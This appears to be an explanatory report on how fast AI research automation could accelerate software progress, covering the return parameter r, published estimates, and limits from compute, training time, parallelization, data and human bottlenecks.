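More labour raises the growth rate. Better software lowers it, because researchers have already found the improvements that got it there. While humans do all the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire. Full automation changes this, because better software now supplies the labour. If doubling software quality lets the chips run twice as many researchers, then *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives

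growth rate = *k*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the exponent of *A* is positive, so the growth rate rises as software improves. Chan and colleagues define *r* as *λ*/*β*, so the condition is *r* > 1.

This is the same *r* as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose research labour grows at a steady percentage rate. Software can grow steadily too, but only if the boost from extra labour exactly cancels the drag from harder ideas. That happens when software grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as labour. With an *r* of 1.5, for example, every two doublings of labour go with three doublings of software. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from the history of human research, long before full automation. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, which passes 1 at the same point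 but is otherwise a different number.)

When *r* is below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the one before, but progress can still be fast for a while. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. If *r* is 3 instead, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

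When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to this path by putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID lockdowns.

Fast progress and self-sustaining acceleration are therefore different and easy to confuse. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. The model uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of a disease, that is above 1 if the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. In the simplest version of the model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing this number. The number can also be above 1 for some time before any acceleration is noticeable. A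 steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence of whether a company's number is above 1.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, the averages of central estimates from three fields of AI research. This makes *r* about 1.39. When software quality doubles, the doubled labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64, while the added difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

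They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Software has to double about 8.5 times for progress to become ten times faster. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software quality has risen 512-fold.

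The result depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes, because all the times are proportional to it. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress including 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. At 3 times a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 29. But the example also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, which would mean that millions of AI researchers are initially no faster than a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that full automation would soon cut the doubling time to a month or two. With a first doubling of one month, progress would speed up another tenfold in less than four months.

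The value of *λ* is also suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The estimate may be high because computing power was growing alongside the number of researchers, and some of its effect was attributed to them. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the individual values of *λ* and *β*. If both were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

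A *λ* of 1.40 gives absurd results when full automation suddenly increases the amount of labour. A thousand times as much labour would make progress about 16,000 times faster, so a year's progress would take around half an hour. Chan and colleagues warn that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour, because economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few percent a year.

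### Why the equation breaks down before infinity

In the 17-month example, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. The twentieth would take less than a day, and the thirtieth just over an hour.

In reality, growth couldn't become infinite in a finite time. One reason is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back at once, whereas an AI system has to find an improvement, test it and build it into a successor before the successor can look for the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that if every turn of this loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large each gain is. Growth could still be extraordinary. For example, software that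 improved 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 16-fold on successive turns would eventually outpace any exponential. But to reach infinity, the turns would have to keep getting shorter, quickly enough that infinitely many fitted into a finite time. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely.

Burtsev's model has a related speed limit. However much research effort a company adds, the effects of an improvement can grow by at most a fixed factor per development cycle. Once it reaches that limit, the company can go faster only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback loop.

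Software on a fixed set of chips can presumably also get only so good. As it approaches that ceiling, *r* must fall below 1 and eventually to 0, since no amount of research could improve perfect software. Nobody knows how far away the ceiling is. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect it just above human level, because humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest species possible.

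Ord sketches a path that accounts for both limits. Progress speeds up well beyond its human-driven pace as AI shortens each turn of the loop. Once the turns can't get any shorter, it grows at a steady percentage rate, then finally levels off. On this view, the growth equation could describe the early acceleration quite well, just as exponential growth describes a colony of bacteria until the food runs out.

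### How researchers estimate r

To estimate *r* for a field, researchers compare how fast its software improved with how fast its research effort grew. Forethought starts with computer vision, where the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI had measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and found a median *r* of 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem called Boolean satisfiability.

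Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these data leave out. They reasoned that *r* could be up to twice as high because of improvements made after a model's main training run, and perhaps twice as high again because of new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture. This led them to a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress may have relied on growing computing power. These adjustments depend much more on judgement than on data, and they are large enough to move the estimate to the other side of 1.

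Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for three fields in 2025, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% intervals are wide, at 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Several of these studies rely on the same history of computer vision, so they don't independently confirm each other.

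One weak point is that Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses useful work from elsewhere. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which came from computer vision. Missing these contributors affects the estimate of *r* only if their number grew at a different rate from the number counted. Suppose software doubled three times while the number of people counted doubled twice, so that *r* appears to be 1.5. If the full group of contributors had doubled only once, the true value would be 3, and if it had doubled four times, the true value would be 0.75.

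The estimate of *r* depends just as much on how software progress is measured. Tadepalli cites one estimate that staff numbers at leading companies have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, *r* is about 1.25 if software improves 3-fold a year, and about 2.6 if it improves 10-fold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

A more serious problem is that all this software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly. Researchers could run more experiments each year and look for techniques that worked at scales nobody had tried before. The Transformer, for example, brings much larger gains when training compute is high than when it is low. In a software-only takeoff, the stock of chips would stay roughly fixed, so *r* would probably be lower than the historical estimates.

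The effect could be very large. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. That leaves a gain of only about 2.6-fold at every scale, or 9% a year. Dividing this by the growth in staff would give an *r* of about 0.1. This probably underestimates *r* in a takeoff, because a company with its computing power fixed at today's enormous scale could keep looking for techniques that work there. But it could no longer find easy improvements by moving to new scales.

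The estimates could also be too low for other reasons. Most leave out gains from post-training and from the tools that agents use, and AIs doing research might learn more from small experiments than people do. Most of the central estimates of *r* are above 1, so a true value above 1 is quite plausible. But nobody has measured *r* in the situation that matters, where AIs do the research with a fixed stock of chips.

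### More researchers or better ones

The derivation of *r* also assumes that research labour is proportional to software quality, *A*. Whether this is reasonable depends on what *A* measures, which researchers haven't settled, and Chan and colleagues consider two possibilities. If *A* measures inference efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to run a system of a given ability, then doubling *A* clearly lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *A* measures training efficiency, doubling it produces a better system instead. The equation still works if the better system is worth twice as many researchers, but Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable. The equation fits inference efficiency best, but the existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency.

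Ord points out that a model in which AI only becomes cheaper to run describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. But intelligence is hard to model directly because there is no agreed scale for it. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Neither scale is obviously better, and an estimate of *r* on one doesn't carry over to the other.

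Counting copies can also give implausible results. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation implies a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

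In Tadepalli's model, research needs many different tasks, and extra work on one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. With efficiency gains alone, Amdahl's law eventually limits progress, because humans still have to do the tasks AI can't. Capability gains alone also stop helping, because the number of chips is fixed and every newly automated task takes computing power from the others. Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of gain come fast enough. Each kind has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1.

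Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of this trend that came from more computing power, the central estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. That assumption works reasonably well for software tasks, but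 choosing a research direction might take a person an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of coding.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability alone improved fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are poor and come from different periods. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Because humans always keep some share of the tasks in the model, it describes the approach to full automation and can't be used to confirm or refute the result for what happens afterwards.

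The model also doesn't fully solve the problem of the first-year students. Tadepalli counts an AI's improvement at a task it can already do as an efficiency gain, as though one excellent piece of work were worth several adequate ones. An AI with much better research taste than any human would therefore count only as a more efficient source of human-level judgement. If better judgement could open up lines of research that no number of ordinary researchers would find, the model would understate how much progress could accelerate.

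Efficiency is probably the limiting factor, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

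That rate is hard to measure from outside AI companies. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If better software explained the whole drop, Tadepalli's efficiency return would be about 3. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. One estimate uses the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and removes the effect of better hardware. It finds a gain of 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, which would put the return at about 1.4. The 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.75-fold a year, and the lower end would put the return at only about 0.5. AI companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing how much computing power each new model needs to do a fixed set of research tasks.

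## What could hold the acceleration back

An *r* above 1 would not guarantee a takeoff, because the growth equation includes only researchers and how hard the remaining ideas are to find. AI research also needs chips for experiments, training data and time for training runs to finish, and some steps still need people. If any of these ran short, adding AI researchers would help less and less. How much each shortage matters depends mainly on whether the researchers could work around it.

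### Chips for experiments

In a software-only takeoff, the AI workforce grows while the stock of chips doesn't, so each researcher has less computing power for testing ideas. How much this slows progress depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Researchers might, for example, choose their experiments more carefully or design smaller ones. If they are complements, like taxi drivers and taxis, they are useful mainly in combination, and adding more of one does little without the other.

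Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula for research effort, with labour *L* and compute *K* equally important at the start, is

effort = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays the same.

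| Increase in labour | *σ* = 2 (substitutes) | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.5 (complements) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (*σ*) is 0.5, adding labour alone can at most double research effort. At a *σ* of 0.8, which makes them weaker complements, the ceiling is 16 times the original effort. So even if labour and compute are complements, full automation could bring a large one-off increase in speed, but it couldn't keep increasing research effort forever on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that progress would then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, so that even a fixed human staff would go faster and faster. They consider this fairly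 implausible.

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted heavily towards it, which suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes. The estimate of *σ* was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. If the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, an experiment at that scale needs ten times the compute. Measured this way, the cost of an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that experiments and researchers are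 complements, so companies can't easily replace one with the other. The estimate of *σ* in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The same companies' spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. Neither estimate is strong evidence. Accounting for the size of training runs reversed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, which is on the complements side of 1 but too close to be statistically distinguishable from it.

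The second version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a company divides its computing power between research and training. It came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, even though the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

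Many researchers see compute as a possible limit. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews, though some of those 11 researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve.

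The usual reply is that AI researchers would learn to get more out of small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale were as informative as a full-scale one, a company could run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a single improvement of this kind only raises the ceiling, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments for acceleration to continue.

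More efficient software doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion, so an experiment at a given fraction of frontier scale still takes the same share of the company's chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers could also turn to methods that depend less on compute, or find improvements that don't require experiments. Both are plausible, but there is little evidence on how much they would help.

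### Improvements that only work at large scale

Some of the best improvements also barely show up in small experiments. As the previous section described, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they studied depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise their estimates as progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of frontier models. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, the slower rate implies an *r* of only about 0.46.

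Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose that capability *C* depends on the quality of algorithms *A* and on training compute *T* as follows:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers then raise *A* to 1,000 but *T* stays at 10, capability is still 100, because the company doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. If it later doubles its training compute, capability rises to 400. On this view, a burst of automated research could produce good ideas that become useful only as new chips arrive.

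But researchers may have found so many scale-dependent improvements because they were looking for them. A company that expects to have ten times the compute in two years has strong reason to develop methods for it, and little reason to perfect methods for small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would look for different kinds of improvements, much as academic labs with small budgets do today. Historical data can't show how quickly it would find them, because the leading companies' computing power has kept growing.

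### Steps that still need people

Amdahl's law, which limited the effect of faster coding, also applies to the whole research process. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

The share of research tasks that AI performs is rising. Suppose AI does its part almost instantly, and the part left to humans starts at half of the original work and halves every six months. Research would start at twice its old speed, then reach four times that original speed after six months and 16 times after 18 months. Progress would keep getting faster even though humans were the bottleneck throughout. The acceleration would stop if some task resisted automation. If humans always had to do 5% of the original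 work, research could never exceed 20 times its old speed.

In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek consider this race between automation and bottlenecks in both software and hardware research. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper shows that an explosion is possible in principle if automation advances fast enough in both. Including hardware matters because the feedback loops reinforce each other. In the version of this framework that Cunningham and colleagues use, progress accelerates if the combined strength of the loops is above 1. As a hypothetical example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but it could sustain an acceleration if better AI also brought in more chips and revenue, through loops that added 0.4. These other loops take longer, so the acceleration might take years rather than months.

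Researchers have little data on which tasks will be the last to be automated. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 of the 25 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already generate plenty of both. A PhD student argued that a few exceptional ideas matter far more than the rest, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise exceptional ideas in advance.

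Most of the interviewed researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers knew more about the latest systems, but they also had more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The sample wasn't random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews also took place before most of the automation described earlier in this report. Claude's rising success rate at choosing the next research step is some evidence that judgement is improving too.

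### Waiting for training runs

A training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. If every improvement required training a new model from scratch, and work on each model could start only after the previous one was ready, there could be at most four generations a year.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways around the delay caused by long training runs. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting a new one. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten the run. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can produce a model of the same quality in six weeks instead of three months, but it can't use the same gain to train a better model. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

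Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time". A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, as the previous section explained, and it also limits how fast ordinary growth can be. If each turn of the loop makes AI 50% better, four turns a year make it about 5 times better, and twelve make it about 130 times better. Growth is steady rather than accelerating in both cases.

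The feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. Ord roughly estimates that developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, improving a model's main training process takes months, and redesigning the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. The fastest loops also affect the smallest part of the system. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own surrounding software would probably make some gains and then stop improving, because the model underneath stays the same. To sustain fast progress, a company would also have to speed up the slow loops.

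*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that gains over a few generations don't necessarily imply sustained acceleration, which also depends on how long each generation takes and what resources it needs. Ord recommends that developers report their generation times, which would show whether the slow loops are getting shorter.

Slow feedback loops don't make a takeoff safe, though. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would still see a decade of AI progress every year.

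### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of chips and short training runs, a company might not be able to use millions of AI researchers at once. The growth equation assumes that doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes, test them and probably repeat the process several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let more engineers test ideas at the same time, but the tools available at any given moment limit how many engineers can be useful.

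Trammell calls tools for dividing and combining researchers' work "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, historical estimates of *r* come from a period when parallelization hardly limited research, and we can't tell from them what would happen once it did.

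After full automation, the outcome would depend on how quickly the limit rose. If it rose at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual test of *r* > 1 would still apply. If it rose more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. If it rose just fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without causing the rate to keep rising indefinitely.

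Experiments themselves are part of the limit, because many of the calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. A company also can't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

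The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million researchers each need something useful to do, and they need to learn from each other's results. AI systems should coordinate much better than people, because a new copy can start with all the information existing copies have and can read their code and experiment logs without months of onboarding. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but the limit would still be finite.

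Copies of the same model also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, because neural networks are easier to modify than brains.

Limits on teamwork matter less if AI researchers become better rather than just more numerous. A company whose AI researchers had twice the research taste could progress faster without adding more of them. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He mainly objects to the usual evidence for it and to forecasts of when it will happen.

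Researchers at METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that human labour on this problem costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This is consistent with agents finding the easy improvements quickly and then struggling to find more.

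The result does not show where the limit on teamwork lies, because the agents' curve comes from a single run and better agents might not get stuck at the same point. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a problem of this kind for a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

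### Data and automatic checking

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from examples that people wrote for them. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write examples that demonstrate how to do something better than any human can.

In mathematics and coding, developers have found a way around both problems. A model makes many attempts at a task, a computer checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the successes. No human has to know the solution. The method works best when checking is quick, cheap and reliable, as when a program either passes its tests or fails.

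Much of AI research provides fast, measurable feedback. For example, an agent can change some code and measure within minutes whether it runs faster. But other questions take far longer to settle. To find out whether a new model design works at the largest scale, a company may have to train a very large model, so a shortage of compute can limit feedback. In biology, the answer may depend on slow and expensive laboratory work. Some tasks have no agreed measure of success.

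Ord argues that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not produce systems that are good at work whose quality a computer can't easily score. Efficiency could then improve enormously while some abilities hardly changed. METR's time horizon, a measure he discusses, could in theory become infinite if an AI system made no mistakes on the kinds of tasks in the test. The system could still be worse than a human at learning new skills or being creative.

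Experts disagree about how serious the data problem is for the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study arguing that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the data they have, so a shortage of data needn't stop progress. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If Millidge is right, the feedback loop depends largely on whether AI can produce better data. Filtering out bad training text is probably a one-time gain. But AI systems could also help design new tasks and simulated environments for training, which developers are only beginning to learn to do well. Data came up as a limiting factor in only 5 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues.

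### Growth spurts and narrow gains

These limits affect some kinds of research much more than others, so AI progress might accelerate in one area and not elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will cause temporary growth spurts.

Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, but making it 100 times more efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. Overall efficiency nearly doubles at first and then almost stops improving, however much more efficient AI makes that process. An observer could easily mistake the early gains for the beginning of a takeoff. Progress would pick up again only if AI learned to improve the other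 process too.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as in making trained models run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures, because testing them takes many resources. If companies published which kinds of improvements AI was contributing to, outsiders could better judge whether a speed-up was likely to last.

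AI could also become extremely good at AI research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect economic output. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's ability to help run a hospital or a building site rose slowly. The difference might come from data, since practice problems are easy to generate for speeding up code but hard to generate for managing a hospital ward.

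AI's economic effects have so far been small compared with its gains on tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But new technology usually takes time to spread, and most of the period surveyed came before today's agents, so the survey is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

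Gains limited to work that computers can check would still cover a lot, since that work includes much of mathematics and software as well as AI research. These gains could also lead to broader ones. An AI system working only to improve its benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could help with many tasks that lack good training data.

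However, the shortage of chips would eventually limit a purely narrow acceleration. Companies pay for new chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue later. If AI stopped becoming more useful to customers, both sources would become less reliable. Local opposition to data centres could also slow the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that Americans' objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

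### The case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, combines several of these limits in his essay *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI models have become central to building their successors, and he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. But he thinks friction reduces the gains from each round of self-improvement, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

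Lambert mainly argues that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers the excitement about "AutoML", an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, when he was a PhD student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job. The comparison is only partly convincing, because AutoML searched through options people had laid out for it, whereas today's agents can write new code and diagnose why an experiment failed.

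Lambert also expects diminishing returns from using more agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. AI systems can assign the tasks instead, which weakens this argument, although Lambert expects them to run into the same problem before long. Trammell's work supports the idea that coordination has a limit, but suggests that the limit could be far higher for AI systems than for people.

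The remaining friction is human control over spending. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power without human involvement. He expects this to slow progress by a fairly small amount. Companies could also loosen this control under competitive pressure.

Progress may accelerate despite friction, as it could in the toy model from the previous section, where each improvement was harder to find than the last. Lambert makes a good case that the losses are real, but he doesn't estimate their size. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, which fits his view if this was a one-time increase to a new steady pace. If the pace keeps rising without a matching increase in chips and staff, his forecast of roughly linear progress will be hard to defend.

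## Whether progress is self-sustaining yet, and how fast takeoff could go

Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, but the company has also had more chips and staff. Progress is self-sustaining only if it would keep accelerating without such additions. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough for this, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Their conclusion depends heavily on numbers that outsiders can only estimate. Forecasters disagree even more about what comes next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

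### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to a company's research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They describe each link with an elasticity. Progress is self-sustaining if the three multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

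The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is the *r* of earlier sections, except that research effort here includes compute as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Anthropic has adapted for its own use. Across models, multiplying training compute by *e* (about 2.7) goes with a rise of about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They define capability as *e* to the power of the index, so they can use the 6.5 directly as an elasticity in their formula.

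The remaining factor is how much research effort a company gains from more capable AI. There is almost no evidence on this, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large the gain must be to pass the test. Each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%, since 1 / (1 × 6.5) is about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research about 15% more productive.

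One estimate of how much effort each point has added compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. Studies then had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so the estimate starts from an uplift of about 1. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9%. For the average to be 15% or so, the uplift would have needed to reach about 12.

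The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their uplift. Uplift also measures how much more work people get done, while the formula uses total research effort, which includes experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, four times the labour only doubles research effort, and the gain is about 4% per point. The 16 points are uncertain too. The survey was about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI's margin of error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone spans about five points.

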